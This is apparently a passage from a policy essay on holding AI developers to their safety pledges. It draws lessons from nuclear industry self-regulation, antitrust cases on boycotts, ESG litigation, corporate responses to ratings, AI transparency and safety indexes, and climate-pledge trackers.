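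INPO still needed outside help with its hardest case. For years it had pressed the Philadelphia Electric Company to improve its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little success. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

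| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked members? | At first, mainly the members themselves | Inspectors from INPO and other operators |
| What could happen to a poor performer? | Expulsion in theory | Embarrassment before peers and higher premiums |
| What outside force stood behind it? | Pollution laws and public emissions records, neither tied to the programme's codes | A regulator that could close a plant, and a law that shares the cost of accidents |

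The law in the last row is the Price-Anderson Act. If damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. This shared liability gives each operator a direct financial reason to worry about the others. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their situation well.

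AI developers share some of this danger, because a disaster caused by one could bring harsh regulation on all of them. They have no equivalent of Price-Anderson, and they compete much more directly than the nuclear operators of the 1980s, most of which were local monopolies. A nuclear operator gained little when another's plant closed for repairs, but if OpenAI stopped selling its best model for six months, Anthropic and Google could take its customers.

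### Group boycotts in American law

The Hansa eventually used its power to crush competing traders, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such abuse. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Those harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. A group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, can break the law even when the target has behaved badly.

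A guild of American dress designers tried to stop shops from selling cheap copies of its members' designs. It blacklisted shops that wouldn't cooperate, sent people to check on the others, and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop. This scheme was very close to the guild model. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled that it was illegal, and would have been even if copying designs had been against the law.

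Courts don't automatically condemn every joint refusal to deal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should weigh the competitive effects of a buying cooperative's decision to expel a member, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. An AI industry body could therefore probably expel a developer for breaking its pledges if membership brought only meetings and the use of a logo, but the developer would lose little. Expulsion would be a strong punishment if membership brought computing power, but it would also carry a much greater legal risk.

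Requiring a safety certificate doesn't remove the antitrust risk either. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater manufacturer said that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its product, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Cloud companies that agreed to serve only developers with a particular evaluator's approval might face a similar lawsuit.

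Boycotts with political aims have more protection. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand racial equality, and the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) that the First Amendment protected its nonviolent activities. Members of the public who refused to use a chatbot until its maker restored a safety pledge would have a good claim to the same protection. But in 1990 the Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said that better pay would also help their clients, but the Court treated the boycott as price-fixing because they competed with one another and stood to gain from it. Businesses that jointly boycotted an AI developer would be safest if they had nothing to gain commercially.

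Customers can avoid most of these problems by reading the same information and deciding separately. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), where cement companies shared the names of customers who were behind on their bills, but each decided for itself whether to give credit. Lenders who use a credit bureau also decide separately, so they do not need to organise a boycott.

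Sharing a list can still be illegal if its purpose is to organise a boycott. In 1914 the Court ruled against lumber retailers who had circulated the names of wholesalers that sold directly to consumers. The retailers wanted to punish these competitors, whereas the cement companies wanted to avoid bad debts. Nobody had expressly promised to stop buying from the wholesalers, but the Court inferred a conspiracy from how the retailers used the list.

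A public tracker of broken AI safety pledges is fairly safe legally, particularly if it doesn't tell customers what to do. A hospital acting alone could go further by adding a clause to its contract that lets it leave without penalty if a named evaluator finds a serious breach. Competing hospitals would need legal advice if they agreed to demand the same clause.

### Texas v. BlackRock

Climate campaigns have tested how far investors can act together. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest American asset managers. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states alleged that the firms used their shares in coal companies to cut coal production, and that this raised prices. The states cited as evidence the firms' membership of climate groups such as Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset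 Managers initiative.

In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The states had no evidence of a written agreement among the asset managers to cut coal output, so the judge looked at circumstantial evidence. He pointed to their joining a climate initiative at around the same time, their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change", and their votes against coal company directors over climate disclosures. The ruling did not establish that the asset managers had conspired, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible.

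Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it can't urge companies to cut carbon emissions or threaten to sell their shares to influence them. It also can't join organisations that require members to pursue climate goals.

BlackRock and State Street are still defendants. BlackRock blames the fall in coal production on declining demand from power plants. In March the two companies asked the judge to dismiss part of the case, and in May they were still arguing that the link between their investments and household electricity prices was too indirect, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) predicts that the companies would win on appeal even if they lost at trial, most likely by arguing that the First Amendment protects investors who act on their beliefs.

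The politics of the case have also changed, because Democrat Nathan Johnson won the November election for Texas attorney general (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outgoing attorney general, Ken Paxton, has been dropping some lawsuits and that Johnson plans to review all the others. Even if Texas withdrew from the BlackRock case, the other states could continue it.

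Federal regulators have also discouraged investors from acting together. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission decided not to charge the three fund companies over a 2021 shareholder revolt at ExxonMobil (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). But it warned that investors who join forces to influence a company could face more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

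### How the Banking Alliance fell apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, ended without losing a court case. Its members had promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Unlike the validators that check individual companies' climate targets, the alliance asked competing banks to make a promise together. Republican state officials investigated the American members and threatened to withhold state business from banks they thought were boycotting oil and gas.

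The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024 and January 2025. The alliance loosened its rules that April, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left over the summer. In October the remaining members voted to stop operating as a membership organisation, and the alliance closed.

Banks left the alliance only partly because of legal fears. Lending to oil and gas companies was profitable, and President Trump's return had made climate commitments politically risky. Each departure also made membership less attractive to the remaining banks, because more of their competitors were now free of its restrictions. The alliance had nothing comparable to access to the Hansa's trading posts that it could withdraw from a bank that left.

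The asset managers' initiative survived by dropping its commitment to reach net zero by 2050. It had once included 18 of the 20 largest American asset managers, according to NYU Stern, but it relaunched without any of the top American firms on the day Vanguard settled.

### Could AI developers agree to pause?

If the leading AI developers agreed to stop training more powerful models, they would be competitors limiting their output together, which courts treat with great suspicion under antitrust law. The developers would probably argue in their defense that racing to build these models was dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers similarly defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was too dangerous.

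A narrower agreement would be easier to defend. Developers could agree on how to test for biological-weapons risks and share the results, while each decided for itself whether to release its model. A court would be more likely to weigh the benefits of this agreement against any harm to competition. An agreement that no developer would release a model until all had passed the test would be riskier, because the slowest developer could hold up the others.

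Each developer could instead publish its own conditions for pausing, as Anthropic has done. A company can generally delay its own product, and it may consider what its competitors are doing. But if several companies paused at once, a court might infer a secret agreement. The Texas ruling relied partly on parallel behaviour and a shared moral purpose, and AI developers would show both if they paused in the same month after signing the same statement about preventing catastrophe. A developer would have a better defence if it could show that its own test results had led it to pause.

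Encouragement from the White House wouldn't necessarily protect companies that act together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had fixed prices argued that government officials had known about and approved it. The Supreme Court said that informal approval gave them no immunity. The September 2026 accord is less risky because its main requirements, internal controls and outside audits, don't limit what the companies sell. Agreeing to stop training at the president's informal request would be riskier.

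Developers have safer ways to involve the government. They can lobby together for a law that requires a pause, since the First Amendment protects joint petitions to government, even by competitors. They can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance, although its approval wouldn't stop a state attorney general from suing.

The Defense Production Act goes further by allowing the president to arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't work. Such an agreement could let willing developers pause together without the antitrust risk, but a developer that refused to sign could keep training and take their customers.

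## How companies respond to being rated

A public tracker carries less legal risk than an organised boycott, but its only penalty for a developer that breaks a pledge is a bad grade. Much of the evidence on how companies react to grades comes from ratings of pollution and charitable giving. Some companies improved after a bad grade, others ignored it, and one group behaved worse after a good grade.

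### A bad grade for pollution

KLD Research & Analytics was an American firm that rated companies for investors who cared about social responsibility. In 2001 it began rating all of the 1,000 largest public companies in the United States, and in 2003 it added the next 2,000. The companies didn't volunteer, and KLD chose them by size rather than environmental record, so researchers could compare the newly rated companies with others that KLD still didn't rate.

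*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) compared the toxic emissions of several hundred rated and unrated companies. Those with poor grades later cut their emissions more than unrated companies or companies with better grades did. Cleaner technology alone can't explain the difference, because the unrated companies could buy it too.

The companies that could improve cheaply reacted most. In an earlier draft, *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel identified them by whether they released more toxic chemicals per dollar of sales than was typical in their industry. Such a company usually has some easy fixes left. One electronics firm described in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) reduced its lead emissions by replacing a plating bath every 24 months instead of every 18. Chatterji and Toffel found no sign in their draft that poorly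 rated companies responded if they were already efficient.

The draft also estimates that the rate of penalties for breaking environmental laws fell by about 43% at poorly rated companies, relative to companies that KLD never rated. Companies report their own emissions, but the government decides whom to penalise, so creative reporting is less likely to explain this result.

Investors also acted on KLD's grades. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006, the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's shares. AI trackers write mainly for policymakers and the public, who can't respond so directly.

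### When competitors are rated too

Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion to ask whether a company's emissions also depend on how many of its competitors have grades. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. On average, companies with grades polluted less as KLD rated more of their competitors, while companies without grades showed no clear change. The pattern depended heavily on regulation:

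| The company's own grade | Lightly regulated industry | Heavily regulated industry |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear response | Lower emissions |
| Neutral, mixed or good | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |
| None | No clear response | Lower emissions |

In highly competitive industries, poorly rated companies also responded to having rated competitors. This may be because customers and investors who want to avoid a company with a bad rating have more alternatives when its competitors are rated too. Unrated companies may have expected KLD to rate them next, or copied the companies it praised.

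I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The average estimate is that emissions fall by 6.6% for each percentage-point increase in the share of competitors with grades, so a ten-point increase would roughly halve emissions. That is hard to believe, and the method can exaggerate percentage changes when some companies report almost no emissions. Sharkey and Bromley also describe the differences between industries as preliminary, because nobody assigned companies to industries at random.

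Even so, the results favour the mixed view. If AI developers behave like these companies, a bad safety grade will have more effect once regulators are watching. Until then, it may have little effect on developers that no tracker covers.

### Companies that retreated from praise

KLD had been rating the largest companies since the early 1990s, and it labelled a company generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. Its founders hoped that companies without the label would start giving more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that those companies didn't change their giving, while companies with the label cut theirs by about a quarter, from an average of just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

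The gap between the two groups had lasted for many years before the ratings began, so this doesn't seem to be a case of unusually generous companies drifting back to normal. Lewis and Carlos suspect two causes. Most of the business world then believed that managers should maximise returns to shareholders, so a reputation for generosity could make a manager look careless with shareholders' money. Managers were also wary of the extra scrutiny that comes with praise. Their fears had some basis, since financial analysts and large investors did eventually mark down companies with favourable ratings.

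Some companies may instead have worked out how little they could give and still keep the label, since average giving after the cuts was about the same as KLD's cut-off.

An AI developer that tops a safety ranking could face a similar problem if its investors think that caution means falling behind. A tracker might avoid some of this by reporting broken promises instead of praising restraint, because even investors who dislike spending on safety may object to a company misleading people about it.

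### Raising the score without improving

Companies can also try to raise their rating without improving what it is meant to measure. The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland interviewed law school administrators, employers and alumni about the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. According to Sharkey and Bromley's summary of the findings, the schools first denounced the rankings. But applicants and employers used them to compare schools, so the schools turned to activities that would raise their position, even when the benefit to students was less clear. For example, a school could raise the average test score of its new students without improving its teaching, by moving scholarship money from poor applicants to those with high scores.

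Interviews can show how this happens but not how common it is, which the Gujarat experiment did measure. Under the old audit system, most plants that exceeded the limit for airborne particles had obtained reports that listed them as compliant.

Sharkey and Bromley doubt that companies gamed KLD's ratings much. Companies had to report their emissions by law and could be fined for lying. Emissions also fell while the share of rated companies with good grades dropped from 11.5% in 2001 to 4.7% in 2004, whereas gaming should have improved grades without changing emissions. The drop in good grades is weaker evidence than it looks, because KLD added many smaller companies in 2003, which could have lowered the share by itself.

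### What decides between the two

A simple comparison of costs fits all these cases. Let *b* be what a better grade is worth to a company, *c* the cost of earning it by really improving, and *g* the cost of raising the score without improving. If the company fakes an improvement, it has a probability *p* of being caught, which would cost it *F*. It will really improve if

*c* < *b* and *c* < *g* + *pF*

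Suppose a better grade is worth 10 to a company, real improvement costs 8, and a cosmetic change costs 3. The company makes the cosmetic change. But if an auditor has a one-in-four chance of exposing it, and exposure would cost the company 24, the cosmetic change costs 9 on average, so the company chooses real improvement.

But if real improvement costs 12, the company won't make it for a grade worth 10, and will still fake it at an average cost of 9. Raising the cost of exposure to 32 would bring the average cost of faking to 11, so the company would stop faking, but it would do nothing instead. A better audit makes scores more accurate, but it improves conduct only if real improvement costs the company less than the grade is worth.

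The polluters that responded to KLD had a low *c*. For the law schools, *g* was low because the rankings measured things a school could change without improving its teaching. Gujarat's auditors faced little risk of exposure until engineers began repeating the auditors' readings. For the generous companies, *b* was negative because the people whose opinions mattered most to managers disapproved of what KLD praised.

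An AI developer spends very little to publish an overdue document but can lose a great deal of money by delaying a profitable model. Trackers should therefore be fairly good at getting developers to publish documents and poor at getting them to pause.

### Stanford's transparency scores

The best record of how AI companies react to a scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main AI model, such as where the training data came from or how much energy training used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

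The rise in scores is good evidence that a rating can change what companies publish. The researchers used the same 100 criteria in both years, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 criteria each. Some of the rise therefore reflects the change in method, but the new information did become public at the researchers' request.

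The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only nine criteria unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which did badly. Comparing only companies that appear in both years removes much of the apparent decline:

| Companies compared | Average change from 2024 to 2025 |
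|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | −17 points |
| The nine scored in both years | About −6 points |
| The seven of those that wrote their own reports both times | About −2 points |

Even the last figure doesn't adjust for the stricter criteria, so it can't show that these seven companies became less open overall. Their individual scores also moved in different directions, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29.

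Some companies clearly withdrew information, which new criteria can't explain. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it didn't.

### Effort aimed at the score

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers had to write averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because more secretive companies are less likely to write a report. On six criteria that outsiders could easily check, companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 and the others 3.5. But much of the gap comes from the effort companies put into reporting. After seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points.

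IBM, which scored 95, copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. IBM did disclose the information, which is what the index is meant to encourage, so this isn't gaming in the sense of the Gujarat audits. It becomes a problem if readers treat the score as a measure of safety. Wan and colleagues note, for instance, that their index led some companies to describe how they protect their model weights, which few had done when Wang and colleagues examined the White House commitments. Customers can now read about those protections, but a company earns the point for describing them whether or not it has improved its security.

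The companies' customers may also explain some of the differences in scores. The four that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and the public. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and has reason to ask where the data came from. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one.

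A company can also refuse to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. One said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers still scored six companies that hadn't submitted reports, because of their importance, but didn't score ten others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leaving out companies that refuse gives the worst performers a reason to refuse, so a tracker would do better to score these companies from public information or list them as having declined.

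### Who answers the AI Safety Index

The response to the Future of Life Institute's survey for the AI Safety Index has improved over time. In July 2025, three of the seven companies answered it, namely OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Five of eight answered in December (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta ignored the July 2025 survey but answered the 2026 one, while xAI answered in July 2025 but not in 2026.

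Filling in the form is one of the Index's 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade slightly just by doing that. The cost comparison predicts this kind of low-effort response.

A company can respond to the Index and still leave a safety pledge unmet. Z.ai responded in both July 2025 and July 2026, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that its chief executive signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. But Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that it publish one. The missing framework was about as clear a breach as a tracker could find, and by then three consecutive editions of the Index had graded the company.

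Other companies did improve their documents. Meta published a more detailed framework, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ in December to C- in July. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- over the same period. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, but its grade fell from C+ to C. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also weakened their pause pledges, so a developer would have trouble telling from these grades which change had affected them more.

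The Index has had no visible success with the pledges themselves. Anthropic, for example, hasn't followed the July 2026 recommendation to restore its promise to pause.

### Other reasons for the same change

An improvement that follows a recommendation may not have been caused by it. Five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks before the summer 2026 Index, but legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were also approaching. The EU could begin penalising violations of its rules for general-purpose AI in August 2026. Wan and colleagues point out that Google was following a risk category in the EU's Code of Practice when it added harmful manipulation to its framework.

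In the September 2026 accord with President Trump, Google agreed to hire an external auditor. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit, but the accord is a simpler explanation for Google's promise, because Nvidia made the same promise and the institute's Index doesn't grade Nvidia.

In December 2025 the Index's reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users, and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. OpenAI was also facing wrongful-death lawsuits. If it made its chatbot safer for vulnerable people, it might have done so more to avoid paying damages than to improve its grade.

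Some restraint comes from inside a company. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported that September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Safety pledges are supposed to produce costly decisions like this one, and the report does not connect it to a tracker. Years of outside criticism may have helped shape OpenAI's standards, but it would be a mistake to count the decision as a success for the Index.

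The strongest available sign that a rating caused a change is a company doing something nobody else had asked for. For example, three companies gave Stanford's researchers a chart of how their AI teams are organised, and it's hard to think who else wanted one. Chatterji and Toffel's method of comparing newly rated companies with the rest would be more convincing, but there are too few leading AI developers to use it. Trackers also choose companies because they are important, so the rated ones would differ from the rest anyway.

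A tracker could run a small experiment instead. The July 2026 Index made 30 recommendations to nine companies. The institute could draw up a similar list, publish a random half of it, and withhold the other half until the next edition. If companies adopted many more of the published recommendations than of the withheld ones, publication would be the likely reason. The institute would have to exclude urgent recommendations from the experiment, because it shouldn't withhold advice about a serious danger for six months.

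## What trackers and validators did for corporate climate pledges

Climate pledges offer more evidence than the pledges of nine AI developers. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, thousands of companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, usually without legal penalty for failing. Outside bodies have recorded these promises for years, and some target dates have passed, so researchers can check what happened to companies that missed them.

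The best-known pledge is net zero, which means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing from the air as much as the company still emits. Companies sort their emissions into Scope 1, from their own operations; Scope 2, from the energy they buy; and Scope 3, from their suppliers and customers.

### Twenty-four months to set a target

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a validator, a body that checks whether a company's target meets a set standard before the company may advertise it as approved. A company that publicly commits to setting a target has 24 months to submit one. SBTi's wholly owned subsidiary, SBTi Services, does the checking, according to the law firm Thommessen. Companies pay for the check, much as bond issuers pay for ratings. SBTi lists the results on a public dashboard, which businesses use to follow their suppliers and investors use to guide decisions,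 according to *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (Frerichs, 2026).

Until 2023, a company that missed the deadline disappeared from the dashboard. *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets* notes that the downloadable data contained no record of it either. A customer therefore could not tell a company that had broken its commitment from one that had never made one.

SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022) ended this practice from 31 January 2023. SBTi now marks a lapsed commitment as "Commitment removed" until the company gets a target validated. SBTi says the company can't make the same commitment again to get more time, and can't cancel a commitment by changing its name. Companies that doubted they could comply had a last chance to leave the dashboard under the old rules.

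The mark means that the company failed to submit an emissions target in time, not that it missed one. This is a fairly modest failure, similar to that of several signatories of the Seoul commitments, which failed to publish a safety framework by the French summit.

### The 239 companies

In March 2024 SBTi marked the net-zero commitments of 239 companies as removed, including those of Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart. About 60% of the 239 still had nearer-term targets in place, according to Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024). SBTi had also surveyed companies that made net-zero commitments between 2019 and 2021, and around half of the respondents named Scope 3 as an obstacle.

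The companies had some excuse. SBTi later said they had joined its campaign before it published its net-zero standard, so they had promised to meet requirements they hadn't seen.

In *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment*, Microsoft dismissed the removal, saying it "in no way impacts" the company's pursuit of its goals. In the next sentence, Microsoft still relied on SBTi's judgment, pointing out that SBTi had validated its near-term target.

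By July 2025, only 17 of the 239 had gone on to get a net-zero target validated, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, these companies set a course without SBTi* (2025). Another 14 had gained near-term targets. SBTi doesn't comment on targets it is still assessing, so some of the rest may have been waiting for a decision.

Others had found different standards. A company with several to choose from doesn't have to satisfy the strictest one. The French retailer Carrefour had its interim targets validated by the ACT Initiative, which uses a method the French government originally developed. Unilever said its plan followed the definition of net zero used by the UN's climate science panel, but didn't explain the difference when Trellis asked. Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever had also signed the Climate Pledge, which sets no cap on offsets. Amazon co-founded that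 pledge, and SBTi had removed Amazon's own net-zero commitment in 2023.

The mark brought few companies back, but the figure of 17 doesn't measure how many companies the threat of a mark deterred from breaking a pledge. The 239 exclude companies that hurried to submit a target before the deadline and companies that decided not to make a promise they couldn't keep. edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges* quotes a statement in which SBTi called the policy "a major disincentive" to commitments without action. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

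Companies kept seeking SBTi validation after the removals. The number with validated net-zero targets rose from about 500 in November 2023 to slightly more than 1,900 by July 2025. By August 2026, more than 11,600 companies had validated targets of any kind, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026).

### A looser standard that looks at results

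In June 2026 SBTi published Version 2.0 of its net-zero standard. The new version no longer requires a net-zero target, which the 239 companies had failed to submit (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*). It puts more weight on five-year targets and requires a plan for meeting them.

SBTi will also look at whether companies make progress, for the first time. Hans and Mooldijk describe this as verifying progress, but SBTi's head of corporate standards more modestly calls it "recognition of company-reported progress" (Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*). If SBTi mostly accepts companies' own figures, its assessments will share a weakness with the scores for the White House commitments, which also relied on companies' own accounts.

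Companies now pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis". One that falls short can stay within the framework if it discloses the obstacles and shows how it is addressing them, according to a statement in ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard*. SBTi will find these explanations hard to check, as the Maghribi merchants did with reported shipwrecks. For example, a car maker's claim that its suppliers caused a missed target may be true, but SBTi would struggle to disprove it if it were false.

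Hans and Mooldijk worry most that companies in the same industry can now choose such different kinds of target that outsiders can't compare them. Even under the old standard, the ultra-fast-fashion company Shein received the same approval as H&M, although Hans and Mooldijk see large differences in the integrity of the two companies' climate strategies. Companies can keep using the old standard until 31 January 2028, so for a while an approval may be based on either standard.

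SBTi's approval becomes less informative if its standard is loose, but a strict standard drives companies towards easier ones. Even so, a five-year target that somebody checks may be worth more than an unchecked promise about 2050.

### When the targets came due

In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang studied 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They searched the companies' disclosures, press releases and news coverage for the results.

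| Outcome | Companies | Share | Press releases about the result | News coverage of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 12 | 14 articles |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | None | 3 companies |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | None found | None found |

The researchers counted a company as "disappeared" if it had set a target for 2020 and they could find no report of the outcome. Some of these companies may have merged or replaced the target with a new one, and others may have stopped reporting because they were failing. The overall failure rate was therefore between about 8%, if none of the 320 disappeared companies failed, and 39%, if all of them did. The pandemic also cut travel and production in 2020, so some companies may have met their targets by accident.

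Even a careful reader could have missed many of the failures. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed to meet their targets. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged that the company had fallen short, and only 16 used words such as "missing" to say so. Three failures reached the news, and the companies had admitted all three in their own reports. This suggests that journalists were repeating disclosures rather than checking targets.

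The press rarely reported outcomes of any kind. Three of the 88 companies that failed received coverage, and the 633 successes drew only 14 articles, an even lower rate. So the press doesn't seem to have been shielding companies that failed.

Missing the targets had no significant effect on companies' share prices or trading volumes. Nor did it lead to significantly worse media sentiment, lower environmental scores or more pressure from shareholder proposals. But Lu (2025) found that media sentiment and environmental scores had improved significantly when the companies first announced these targets. The sample included only 88 failures, so the study could have missed a small effect of failing, and investors who followed a company's annual progress may have seen the failure coming.

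This makes an insincere promise very attractive. Suppose a company gains goodwill by announcing a ten-year target it doesn't mean to meet, and its discount factor is 0.9 a year. A penalty ten years away is worth 35% of its size to the company today. If the chance of exposure is 3 in 88, the penalty would have to be about 84 times the gain to make the promise unprofitable. If exposure were certain, a penalty of about 2.9 times the gain would be enough.

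Lu and colleagues think the lack of public awareness may explain the lack of consequences. They suggest that companies could set a date for announcing the result, as they do for their earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look. They also want monitoring bodies to watch especially for targets that disappear.

### Keeping the old targets

Four research and policy organisations run the Net Zero Tracker with the help of hundreds of volunteers. Its funders include the European Climate Foundation and the IKEA Foundation, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tracks. It records each target's details, such as the end date and which emissions it covers, and keeps earlier versions so that anyone can compare a company's current pledge with its past ones.

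The comparison is useful because companies revise their targets with less publicity than they announce them. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) gives six examples from the database. The Swiss bank UBS postponed a target from 2025 to 2035 and disclosed this on page 44 of a sustainability report, where it described the old target as "replaced". The American bank Wells Fargo dropped its Scope 3 targets and disclosed this in a dropdown section of a web page. Neither bank hid the change completely, but readers needed to know the old target to see what had happened.

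In July 2026 the Net Zero Tracker released a dataset of how targets have changed since the Paris Agreement. Its first analysis of backtracking, in *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), covers the world's 50 largest listed companies. More of them seem to have weakened or dropped emissions targets than strengthened them, mostly since 2024. The organisation plans to release a public tool in early 2027 for following such changes.

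The Net Zero Tracker also checks whether targets meet a set of minimum criteria, such as near-term goals, full coverage of emissions and regular progress reports. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 90 of the 1,245 companies with net-zero targets, or 7%, met all the criteria in September 2025. That was twice as many companies as the year before, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. By November 2026 the share had reached 11%. The tracker may have encouraged some of this improvement, but regulators and other standard-setters were asking for similar things.

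### Whether withdrawals are bad news

The head of the Net Zero Tracker is more hopeful about companies' retreats. Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) argues that major companies were mostly withdrawing carbon-neutrality claims they couldn't support, which is a gain in honesty. Targets were also still spreading.

The number of targets has since held up well, despite the political pressure that helped close the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. In November 2026, 64% of the large listed companies in the database had net-zero targets. Of all the governments and companies it covers, 92% had kept the same or a similar target status since 2025.

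But those counts can miss the changes that Tatlow describes. HSBC moved its full net-zero date from 2030 to 2050, but it would count as having a net-zero target both before and after.

The honesty argument works best for claims about the present. If a company can't prove that its product is carbon neutral, customers are better off when it stops saying so. The argument works less well for the 2024 article's opening examples, which include Shell abandoning a 2035 target and Volvo weakening a nearer one. These were promises about future conduct, and the companies had already received whatever goodwill the promises earned. A company that admits it won't meet a target still does better than one that goes silent, as 320 companies did, and punishing the admission too harshly would encourage more silence. A record-keeper could count both against a company but penalize an open withdrawal less.

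### Fewer companies and vaguer promises

Emissions pledges are easier to check than most promises by AI developers, because a company can count its emissions and its target has an end date. They are harder to check than a debt, because accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by roughly a factor of two, according to IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026). A company could therefore appear to halve its emissions by changing its accounting method, unless somebody makes it use the same one throughout.

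Some AI pledges have deadlines, such as the Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks and the September 2026 accord's pledge to hire auditors. These should be among the easiest to enforce. In the earlier example, if the deadline were one year away and exposure were certain, a penalty of only 1.1 times the original gain would deter an insincere promise.

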